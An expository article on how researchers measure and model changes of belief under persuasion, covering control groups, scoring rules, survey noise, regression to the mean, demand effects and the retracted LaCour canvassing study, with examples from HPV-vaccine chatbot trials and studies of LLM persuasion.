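# Measuring and modelling how people's beliefs change under persuasion

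## What a change of belief is and what it takes to observe one

Research on persuasion studies how people's beliefs, attitudes and behaviour change when someone tries to change them through communication. The communication can come from a doctor, a canvasser, a poster or a computer program. In every case, the researcher has to find out what a person thought before and after the communication, and work out how much of the difference it caused.

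Psychologists use such data to test theories of how people revise their opinions. Campaigners want to know how much it costs to persuade a voter. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter for AI chatbots, against $100 for traditional methods. Public health bodies have to choose how to reach hesitant parents. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports that vaccination of American adolescents against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, has stalled at around 60 per cent. Developers and regulators of large language models (LLMs, AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation) want to know whether these systems can manipulate their users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful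 Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 10,101 participants.

### Belief, attitude and preference

A belief is how likely or true a person takes a claim to be, often reported on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, a parent deciding whether to have her daughter vaccinated against HPV might think it 30 per cent likely that the vaccine has serious side effects. An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as the parent's opposition to the vaccination programme at her daughter's school. A preference is what a person would rather have or do, given their beliefs. Given hers, the parent would rather wait a year than book an appointment now. A researcher can check her belief against the facts about side effects, but there is no comparable fact against which to check her preference for waiting.

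These often don't change together. A parent who learns that the vaccine is safer than she thought may not warm to it or book the appointment. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) showed some of their 10,600 participants false claims about the vaccines, and others the same claims followed by a fact-check. The fact-checks raised the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, but did not detectably change their attitudes to vaccines or their intention to get one.

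The null result on attitudes deserves more weight than the one on intentions. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift in attitudes of 0.055 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), but a shift in intentions had to be 0.27 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The study could therefore have missed a modest effect on intentions. Still, *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, another study of COVID-19 vaccination, is consistent with the null result on intentions. It found practically no correlation between how accurate people thought false headlines were and whether they meant to be vaccinated (r = −0.02, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).

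Published studies use the term "belief change" loosely. Akbulut and colleagues use it for results from several different tasks. In one, participants give their stance on a public policy, which is an attitude. In another, they divide an imaginary sum between two investment funds to earn as much as possible, which reflects a belief about returns. In a third, they say which of two food supplements they prefer. The label doesn't show which of these was measured, so a reader has to check the question participants answered.

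### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour by communication. Some writers use the word only for honest argument. Simon, for example, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the umbrella term for any influence on belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. This excludes coercion, which works by "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence.

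They count both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion, and define them for the outputs of AI systems, though the definitions also apply to human speakers. Both are likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. A nurse who takes the hesitant parent through the trial data on side effects is persuading her rationally. If the nurse remarks that good mothers don't dither, she is manipulating the parent, possibly without saying anything false. If she makes up a local outbreak, she is deceiving her.

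Akbulut and colleagues build on these definitions but specify that manipulation *deliberately* circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The 2024 definition depends instead on an output's likely effect on someone's decision-making, which a tester can judge without first settling whether an AI system intends anything.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body.

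Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), one group of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance because the influence is hidden. This fits subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, but not a teenager openly nagging for a new phone, which is a standard example of manipulation. Broadening the definition to every non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone would object to. Other philosophers say that manipulation is tricking someone into adopting a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or a bad reason, as Iago does to Othello, but peer pressure need not involve a trick. Accounts based on pressure short of coercion cover peer pressure but not Iago's trickery,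 and defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen, in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suspects that no definition will capture manipulation.

The dispute is less of a problem for experimenters than it sounds. Anne Barnhill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, has argued that for many purposes it is enough to identify the particular feature of an influence that people object to. Akbulut and colleagues take a similar approach when they count specific tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false promises. But the belief scale measures only the change in the listener, so a ten-point gain from a good argument looks the same as one from a guilt trip. That is why Akbulut and colleagues define their outcome measure as "persuasive efficacy", though elsewhere in the paper they also call it manipulative efficacy.

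### Ask, expose, ask again

In the basic experiment, the researcher asks participants a question, gives them a message, and asks the question again. The difference between a person's two answers is the pre/post change. The researcher then compares the results with those of a control group, people randomly assigned not to get the message.

Sehgal and colleagues did this with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure whether they had. The parents first rated how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within twelve months, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 27.4. (This measures an intention, which goes a step beyond a belief.) About a week later, the parents were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The delay was meant to make it harder for them to guess what answers the researchers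 wanted. One group saw nothing. Another spent at least three minutes reading official health material from their own country. The other two spent at least three minutes with a chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination, which wrote in its usual style for one group and in short conversational replies for the other. The parents then answered the same question again.

The average answer across all parents rose by 9.2 points. This figure doesn't measure the chatbots' effect, because about half the parents never used one and a quarter saw no message at all. Estimating the effects requires comparing each group with the control group. In that comparison, the official material raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations, the chatbot in its usual style by 0.48, and the conversational chatbot by 0.33.

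The meaning of an effect depends on what the control group received. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states the general principle that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, which may simply be the absence of the first. The chatbots worked better than no message but had no advantage over the official material, and a health service that already prints leaflets will care about the second comparison. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the control group turned over information cards that also leaned to one side, so those results compare a conversation with one-sided reading.

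### One person's effect, and the average

The logic behind the control group has a standard notation. Write Y(1) for the answer a person gives after receiving a message, and Y(0) for the answer the same person would have given at the same moment without it. The treatment effect for that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

We can observe Y(1) only for people who receive the message and Y(0) only for people who don't. Each person's other value is a counterfactual, meaning it belongs to a course of events that never took place. Holland calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", and better questionnaires cannot remove it.

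A person's answer before the message can stand in for Y(0), the answer she would later give without the message, if her opinion would otherwise have stayed the same. Holland illustrates this assumption with a light switch. Someone who flicks the switch and sees the lamp come on is sure the switch caused it because he assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the lamp has been flickering all evening, that assumption fails. People's opinions also shift for reasons other than the message. A parent may read the news between the two questions, or the first question may set her thinking, and her second answer would then have differed from her first even without the message.

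Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of each individual's effect. The average of the differences Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), so a researcher can estimate the two averages from different people. Suppose four people rate how likely it is that a vaccine is safe. The table gives each person's later answer both with and without the message, though no real researcher could know both. Each person's answer would rise by 5 points even without the message. The researcher picks two people at random, Ana and Bruno, to get the message.

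| Person | First answer | Y(0): later answer without message | Y(1): later answer with message | Effect | Message? | Later answer the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 | 30 | 50 | +20 | Yes | 50 |
| Bruno | 55 | 60 | 70 | +10 | Yes | 70 |
| Carla | 45 | 50 | 65 | +15 | No | 50 |
| David | 75 | 80 | 75 | −5 | No | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 55 | 65 | +10 | | |

The true average effect is 10 points, but the researcher sees only one later answer per person. Van Buuren notes in *8.2 Problem of causal inference* that at least half of the information needed to calculate individual effects is missing. Ana and Bruno, who received the message, average 60, and Carla and David average 65, so the message appears to have lowered belief by 5 points. This error is due to chance, since Carla and David happened to begin higher. The six possible ways to draw two names out of four are equally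 likely and give estimates of −12.5, −5, 7.5, 12.5, 25 and 32.5, which average exactly 10. Random assignment therefore leaves errors with no systematic direction, though any single estimate can still be wrong. With several hundred people instead of four, a badly lopsided draw becomes unlikely.

The first answers let us compare how much each person changed. Ana and Bruno rose by 20 points on average and Carla and David by 5, a gap of 15. Over the six possible draws, this gap ranges from 2.5 to 17.5 and again averages 10, so the estimate varies far less than it did without the first answers. A researcher who had only Ana and Bruno, with no control group, would have reported 20 and counted the drift as persuasion.

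### From an answer to a model

A usable model of belief change predicts how a given person will respond to a given message. To build one, researchers must first interpret people's reports of their beliefs and then identify what caused any change. When a parent moves a slider to 30, for example, the researcher has to decide whether 30 is her belief, a guess, or the answer she thinks the researcher wants. Random assignment can then identify the cause of a change, at least for averages.

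A change of belief may also fade. Porter and colleagues followed up participants in seven of their ten countries after about two weeks and found that 39 per cent of the original gain in accuracy remained, though this was not quite distinguishable from zero (p = 0.06). In the HPV trial, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions at 45 days, but the official material had a small one (0.17 standard deviations). No group reported more vaccinations than the control group, although Sehgal and colleagues caution that 45 days is a short time to arrange a vaccination and that they recruited fewer parents than planned.

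The last link is an updating rule, a formula that takes a person's prior belief and the message they received and gives the resulting belief. An average effect isn't enough to determine this rule, because different individual changes can produce the same average. The average of 10 in the table includes a gain of 20 and a loss of 5, but it would also be 10 if the message had moved all four people by exactly 10. To distinguish such cases, researchers need to know how the response varies with the starting belief and the content of the message. A belief trajectory, which is a series of reports from one person at several points during a conversation, also helps. An error in the first link invalidates every later one, so if the slider never measured belief, the formula describes how people use sliders rather than how their beliefs change.

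Research ethics limits what researchers may expose people to. A researcher may give a parent an official leaflet, but may not try to persuade her to do something that will really harm her in order to see how well the persuasion works. Akbulut and colleagues call inducing real harm in an experiment indefensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, and they used invented funds and supplements. Researchers who do show people falsehoods must debrief them, explaining what was done and correcting anything false. Porter and colleagues debriefed their participants extensively as soon as the trials were over. The correction protects participants, but it also prevents researchers from observing how long the false belief would have lasted without it. Regulators, however, are concerned with serious cases. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use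 subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Testers can study such harm only through smaller, staged versions of it.

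## Getting from an answer on a questionnaire to a belief

Elicitation means getting a person to report a belief. The easiest method is to offer a statement and an agreement scale. A questionnaire might give the hesitant parent the sentence "The HPV vaccine is safe" and five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Her answer is quick to give but hard to interpret. "Agree" could mean that she thinks the claim is 60 per cent likely or 95 per cent likely, and another parent with the same belief may tick "strongly agree" because he puts everything strongly. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so careful questionnaires include statements worded in both directions. These habits distort a pre/post change less than they distort a single answer, because a person usually answers both questions with the same habits.

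The alternative is to ask for a probability from 0 to 100. A researcher can compare this number with the facts, and can see a move from 60 to 70 that would leave the parent's answer at "agree". But people round to the nearest ten, and an answer of 50 can mean that the person thinks the odds are even, that they have no idea, or that they never touched a slider that started in the middle. If a message takes someone from having no idea to thinking the odds are even, their answer stays at 50.

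### Paying for honest reports

Neither method gives people a reason to answer carefully or honestly. Economists often provide that reason through a scoring rule, which pays people according to what they reported and what turned out to be true.

The obvious rule, multiplying a prize by the probability the person gave to the true outcome, rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the prize if she reports 80 per cent, but 0.8 of it if she reports 100 per cent.

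The quadratic scoring rule removes this temptation by penalising the square of the error. Write q for the report, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The person receives 1 − (1 − q)² of the prize if the claim is true and 1 − q² if it is false. If her actual belief is p, the share she expects is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, (q − p)², which is zero when she reports exactly what she believes and otherwise reduces her expected payment. She therefore expects to earn the most by reporting her true belief, whatever it is.

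This assumes that she cares only about her expected earnings. A cautious person might prefer to report 50, which guarantees 75 per cent of the prize. In 2013 Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published a variant, the binarized scoring rule, which in theory deals with this problem by turning the share of the prize into a chance of winning all of it. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however much she dislikes risk.

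Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs truthfully. They told undergraduates the chance that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to state that chance. Because the researchers had supplied the right answer, they could count any other answer as a false report. The table gives the chances of winning the $8 prize, and its last column shows them for a participant who knows that red is 80 per cent likely.

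| Reported chance of red (%) | Chance of winning if red (%) | Chance of winning if blue (%) | Overall chance of winning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 80 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 70 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 60 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

All participants read that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. A group that also saw the chance of winning for each possible report gave false reports 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for a group that saw no figures. When the right answer was not 50, the rates were 52.8 and 20.3 per cent.

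In the group given the figures, false reports tended towards the middle. The table shows the appeal of reporting 70 instead of 80, which lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue, but lowers the overall chance by only one point. One participant explained that a 50–50 answer would win the $8 three times in four, whichever urn it was. Another group learned the payoffs gradually from feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. The original quadratic rule had the same problem in a separate online test.

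A pull towards the middle also shrinks differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which people estimate how likely they are to have come first in a contest. Among participants who saw no payoff figures, men put their chances 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points, not distinguishable from zero. A persuasion experiment that paid people this way would probably understate its treatment effect for the same reason.

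Payment can still improve accuracy. Earlier studies that Danz and colleagues cite found paid elicitation more accurate than unpaid, and the group that saw no figures could also win $8. But in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed other tests and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. One remedy in the 2022 paper is to ask a coarser question, such as whether the person's belief is above 30 per cent, so that a false answer costs them more. In persuasion research, however, a question with a single cut-off at 30 per cent would miss a move from 40 to 55 per cent.

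Scoring rules also need an answer that someone can check, so they cannot be used for attitudes such as the parent's opposition to the school programme.

### Answers with no settled belief behind them

Paying respondents cannot reveal a belief they don't have. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined the answers of Americans who were asked the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers to it were about as closely correlated over four years as over two, whereas one would expect a weaker correlation over four years if opinions had been changing gradually. Converse found that the pattern fitted a population in which a small group held a firm view and everyone else answered at random. Political scientists call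 such random answers non-attitudes.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On Monday the parent may remember a news story about side effects and put the risk at 60 per cent. On Thursday, though nobody has persuaded her of anything since, she may remember her doctor's advice and put it at 25 per cent.

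If they are right, a message can change a person's answer without teaching her anything, by bringing one consideration to the front of her mind. The effect would fade as other considerations came to mind instead. A questionnaire given straight after the message cannot distinguish this temporary effect from a lasting change of belief.

### Answers given out of party loyalty

Other people have a belief but may report a different one. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about matters of fact, such as whether the economy is growing. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested how much of this disagreement was cheerleading, or knowingly giving the answer that flatters one's party. One of their two experiments paid participants for correct answers, and the other also paid them for answering "don't know". Paying for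 "don't know" matters because people paid only for correct answers have a reason to guess, and may guess along party lines. Small payments of both kinds sharply reduced the gap between the parties. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

The payments show that the unpaid answers depended on the circumstances, but not that people had been lying. A partisan who is unsure of a fact may work out an answer from whatever comes to mind, which will tend to favour her own side. Money may make her think for longer, so that her paid answer is a new judgement rather than one she had been hiding. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, concludes that the gaps between partisans' answers often don't reflect sincere, considered disagreement, but that their cause is difficult to determine. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) is more sceptical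 that people are deliberately insincere, and calls the evidence for this "limited and ambiguous". It argues that partisans often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that hardly changes. A payment or a good argument may get someone to drop one such claim without changing her vote.

Estimates of the size of the problem vary. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a PoliSciData summary, describes the political scientist Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies covering 242 survey questions. His overall estimate of about a quarter is much less than the sharp reduction in the 2015 experiments would suggest. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes a study in which the parties' differing views of the American economy after the 2024 election looked sincere. Insincerity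 therefore seems to explain a minority of the gap on most questions, but the share depends on the topic. Researchers testing persuasion on a partisan claim could pay a random part of their sample for accuracy, to see whether the message still has an effect when insincere answers cost respondents money.

### When asking changes the answer

Asking a parent what she believes can also change her belief, because the first question may make her think about it. If she remembers answering 30, she may answer 30 again to avoid looking fickle, even if her belief has changed.

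Gupta, Karduni and Wall (2023), in *Belief Decay or Persistence?*, measured how much people's answers change when they receive no new information. They asked 101 Americans how strongly two things were related, such as years of education and income, and then showed them a chart of data. The participants gave their belief again immediately afterwards, and once more after playing Tetris for five minutes. More than half changed their answer at least slightly over those five minutes. The researchers had expected beliefs to move back towards the original answer, but they found no systematic drift in that direction. Some participants said they had forgotten the chart, and others said they had found reasons to believe it. Some of the change could also come from imprecision in how people set the on-screen controls. Everyone in the main study answered both right after the chart and after Tetris, so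 the results cannot show whether giving the earlier of these answers influenced the later one.

To find out whether asking a question earlier changes the later answers, a researcher can leave out the earlier question for a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the later answers of the two halves. She then has no first answers for that half, which makes her estimates less precise. In experiments that ask for a belief after every turn of a conversation, each question could affect the answers that follow.

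### How noise affects a change score

A simple model separates what people believe from what they report:

report = belief + noise.

The noise is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the belief. It includes rounding, slips of the slider and whatever happened to be on the person's mind. Cheerleading and the pull towards 50 don't fit the model, because they shift answers in a predictable direction. A question's reliability is the share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in people's reports that comes from real differences in belief. If the reliability is 0.8, a fifth of the variance is noise.

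A pre/post change is much less reliable than the two answers that go into it. Suppose that the reports have a standard deviation of 20 points both before and after a message, so that their variance is 400 each time. With a reliability of 0.8, noise accounts for 80 of that. Suppose also that the first and second reports have a correlation of 0.7. The variance of the change is then 2 × 400 × (1 − 0.7) = 240. Each report contributes 80 of noise, making 160, which leaves only 80 for real differences in how much people changed. The reliability of the change score is 80/240, or about 0.33. When the two variances are equal and the errors independent, the general formula is

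(reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation) = (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.33.

So two-thirds of the variation in how far people seem to have moved is noise. This has little effect on an estimate of the average change, because noise averages out over enough participants. If a message raised everyone's belief by exactly 10 points, the correlation would stay at 0.8 and the reliability of the change score would be zero, yet a large study would still measure the 10 points accurately. The noise is a bigger problem when researchers want to know who changed. If they call the people with the largest gains "persuadable" and look for what they have in common, they are mostly sorting people by noise. Researchers who want an updating rule to predict individual responses have to reduce this noise, for example by asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers.

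### Why extreme answers move back

Noise also makes extreme answers drift towards the average. Suppose that the average answer is 50, the reliability is again 0.8, and both beliefs and noise follow a bell curve. Take everyone who answers 90. Their average belief is not 90 but

50 + 0.8 × (90 − 50) = 82.

If the researcher asks the people who answered 90 again, with no persuasion in between, their answers average 82. Far more people have beliefs a little below 90 than a little above it, so noise pushed more of these people's first answers up than down. On the retest, their noise averages zero. For the same reason, people who first answer 10 average 18 on the retest. This regression to the mean doesn't imply that opinions are converging, because noise moves other people's answers out to 90 and 10 on the retest.

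Many persuasion experiments assign the persuader to oppose whatever the participant first said. A chatbot might argue against a claim with people who answered 90 and for it with people who answered 10. Even if every participant ignored the chatbot, both groups' answers would move 8 points in the direction it argued. If the first answers had a standard deviation of 20, they would be about 16 points from 50 on average, and a persuader with no effect would appear to move the sample by about 3 points. It would also appear to work best on the people with the most extreme views.

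Gupta and colleagues used a design of this kind. They generated each participant's chart to contradict that person's first answer, so some of the initial movement towards the data would probably have happened without the chart. This affects their main question less, because it was about the five minutes after the chart.

A control group solves the problem if its members start with the same spread of answers and wait equally long for the second question. Their answers regress just as far, so subtracting their average change from that of the persuaded group removes the regression. The persuader's side can also be chosen at random. Half of the people who answered 90 then hear arguments for the claim, and their 8-point fall counts against the persuader instead of in its favour.

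### A study whose answers were too stable

Because real answers are noisy, a dataset with too little noise is suspicious. In December 2014, *Science* published *When contact changes minds* by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green of Columbia University. They reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made voters feel much warmer towards gay people, and that the effect lasted for over a year. The dataset contained repeated answers from 11,948 voters. The main measure was a feeling thermometer, which measures attitude by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100.

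David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students who admired the study, set out to extend it. Early in 2015 they noticed that the voters' answers were more stable than any they had seen in a survey that questions the same people repeatedly, but they put their doubts aside. In May, far fewer people responded to their pilot than LaCour and Green had reported, so they contacted the survey firm they believed had done the original work. The firm replied that it didn't know the project and had never employed the person they asked for.

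They went back to the data with the statistician Peter Aronow and reported what they found in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015). Feeling thermometers normally contain a good deal of random error, but among voters in the first experiment whom no canvasser had visited, the first and second readings had a correlation of 0.998. A possible reason, given in an early version of the paper, was that the second questionnaire displayed each person's previous answer as the starting point. The second experiment had no such explanation, yet its correlations between waves of questioning ranged from 0.93 to 0.97.

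The correlations between waves also had the wrong pattern. If people's attitudes are stable and every report carries its own noise, any two waves should be about equally correlated. In the second experiment, each later wave was more closely correlated with the first wave than with the other later ones. That would happen if somebody had created each later wave by adding fresh random numbers to the first answers, in which case the correlation between two later waves should equal the product of their correlations with the first. For the second and third waves, the product is 0.972 × 0.959 = 0.932, and the correlation in the data was 0.931. There was also almost no regression to the mean. An equation that Broockman and colleagues fitted to the second experiment predicts that voters who started at 90 and were not assigned to a gay canvasser would average about 89 at the next wave.

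Other details fitted the same explanation. In the control group, 231 of 1,203 people answered exactly 50 the first time, as people tend to on these scales, but only 34 of 1,039 did so the second time. The first answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey, although the paper described two separate samples from Los Angeles County. When Broockman and colleagues added random noise to the national survey's answers and cut off the results at 0 and 100, the results closely matched a later wave of the study.

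They wrote that no single irregularity was definitive, but that the irregularities together cast doubt on whether the data came from the surveys the paper described. Green requested a retraction on 19 May 2015, and *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May. LaCour published a response disputing the report the next day, according to the Daily Bruin (2015), his university's student newspaper. Some of the stated grounds for the retraction didn't depend on statistics. LaCour's lawyer confirmed, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that participants had not received the payments the paper described and that the paper's statement about sponsorship was untrue.

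Broockman and Kalla, who later ran genuine canvassing experiments, could make these checks only because LaCour's dataset was public. They found the national survey, which was not generally available, in files another researcher had posted with an unrelated article.

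## Separating the effect of a message from everything else

A control group shows what would have happened without the message, but its members have to do something while the treatment group receives it. What the researcher has them do determines what the treatment effect measures.

### What the control group does instead

Suppose a health service wants to test a chatbot that argues for the HPV vaccine. Parents talk to it for ten minutes and then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the vaccine is safe. The control group could do nothing, talk to the same chatbot about holidays, or read a leaflet that argues for the vaccine. With invented averages, the results might look like this:

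| What the parents did | Average belief afterwards | Chatbot's advantage over this group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 8 |
| Talked to the chatbot about holidays | 51 | 7 |
| Read a leaflet arguing for the vaccine | 55 | 3 |
| Talked to the chatbot about the vaccine | 58 | |

All three advantages are true effects of the same chatbot. The 8-point advantage matters to a health service that has no other way to reach these parents. It includes the effects of everything that came with the conversation, such as the good mood a friendly chat might leave.

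Comparing against parents who talk about holidays removes the effect of having a chat. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control, in which participants rated one claim while discussing another. But parents who talk about holidays don't spend ten minutes thinking about vaccines, so the 7 points still include any change that the thinking alone would have produced. The researcher could remove that too by using a control chatbot that asks about the vaccine without taking a side.

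The leaflet covers the same topic and takes the same side as the chatbot, so the remaining 3 points are what conversation adds to reading. Akbulut and colleagues made this comparison using static information cards. The difference in such a study can be small even when the chatbot persuades people, because the reading may persuade them nearly as well.

Some experiments have no neutral group. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated one such experiment, in which half the participants read that genetically modified organisms can prevent blindness and the other half read that their health effects are uncertain. Among members of a randomly recruited American panel, support differed by 16 points on a 100-point scale between the two groups. This is the difference between the effects of the two messages,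 and it could be 16 points even if only one of them changed support.

### Answers meant to please the researcher

A participant who works out which answer the researcher hopes for may give it without believing it. This is called a demand effect, and on a belief scale it looks just like persuasion. The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962. He thought that people tried to be "good subjects" and picked up hints from the recruitment material, the staff and the tasks. For example, a parent who has just heard a chatbot praise a vaccine for ten minutes can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

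Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants behave like this in online surveys. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, participants chose between two news items, each labelled at random as coming from Fox News, MSNBC or USA Today. Some of them first read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In one survey, others read the opposite prediction. The measure of the demand effect was

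(treatment effect among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment effect among people not told).

If participants wanted to help the researchers, telling them the hypothesis should make the treatment effects larger. Mummolo and Peterson checked that participants had understood the information by asking them afterwards to pick the hypothesis from a list. In the first survey, stating it outright raised the share who picked correctly by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, but the treatment effects did not grow.

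The researchers then offered some people a bonus of $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, this sometimes shifted answers in that direction. One experiment asked whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether the country was a democracy. The bonus increased the effect of the country being a democracy by 14 percentage points. The bonus had no detectable effect among participants from a second survey company, or on average across all the experiments.

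People who were told nothing might still have guessed the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson therefore compared participants who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey with those who had not. The next experiment's treatment effect was 6 points larger among the correct guessers, though this difference was not distinguishable from zero. About 38 per cent of participants had guessed correctly, so if the whole 6 points came from a wish to please, the average effect would be inflated by about 0.38 × 6 = 2.3 points. That is small compared with the effect of about 18 points in these experiments, but it would account for most of the chatbot's 3-point advantage over the leaflet.

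De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, reached a similar conclusion for 11 classic tasks. They changed what participants thought the researcher wanted and used the responses to set limits on the demand effect. The limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they considered modest. On a belief scale with a standard deviation of 30, that is about 4 points.

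There is also reason to doubt that the null result on short survey texts carries over to a long personal conversation. Mummolo and Peterson attribute the result partly to the setting. An online survey is automated and impersonal, and each participant sees only one version of the text, so working out what the researcher is comparing takes some effort. Many participants also paid little attention, and a sizeable share could not pick out the hypothesis even after reading it. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), raises this inattention as an objection to the finding, because people who aren't following the experiment can hardly adjust their answers to suit it.

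A conversation weakens all of these protections. The persuader makes its side obvious, and the participant has to read the arguments closely enough to reply. A human persuader can also look pleased or disappointed, as laboratory staff could in Orne's time. The bonus experiment showed that some people can give the desired answer when they have a reason to, and not wanting to seem rude may be enough of a reason. Researchers could test this with Mummolo and Peterson's method, by telling a random half of the people who talk to the chatbot what the expected result is.

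De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. The choice of control group is part of that design. Unlike parents who did nothing, parents who read the leaflet have also received a hint about the desired answer, so using them as the control group cancels at least some of the demand effect. Asking about the belief again days later, in a survey with no visible connection to the conversation, would weaken the hint for everyone.

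### Messages that differ in several ways

The chatbot and the leaflet differ in length, tone and the facts they contain, and only the chatbot can answer an objection. Randomly assigning people to one or the other shows the combined effect of these differences, but not which of them was responsible.

Short texts can also differ in more than the feature being studied. In one experiment that Mummolo and Peterson repeated, participants read about a man who received welfare and then answered a question about access to it. In one version, he had always had a job until he was injured at work. In the other, he was fit and healthy, had never had a regular job and wasn't motivated to get one. The hypothesis was that people are more generous to the unlucky than to the lazy, but the two men also differ in their health and in how long they have worked. In the HPV trial, the chatbot that wrote short conversational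 replies raised intentions by less than the one that wrote in its usual style. If that gap is real, the cause could be the style or the smaller number of facts that fit into short replies.

A researcher can separate the effects of a message's parts by varying them independently. With two tones (warm and neutral) and two amounts of information (many facts and few), she needs four versions of the message. She can estimate the effect of tone by comparing everyone who got a warm version with everyone who got a neutral one, and use the same people to estimate the effect of information. Testing whether facts work better when the tone is warm means comparing two differences, and detecting a gap of a given size between them takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of that size.

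When a language model writes the messages, the researcher can assign only the instruction. A model instructed to be warm may also write more, or leave out awkward facts. Counting the words and facts in each conversation would reveal these differences but wouldn't fully separate their effects from that of warmth, because what the participant says also influences the conversation's length and content.

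### How many people a small effect requires

The smaller the effect, the more people it takes to distinguish it from chance. If each of two groups has n people, and the answers in each group have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the group averages has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(2σ²/n).

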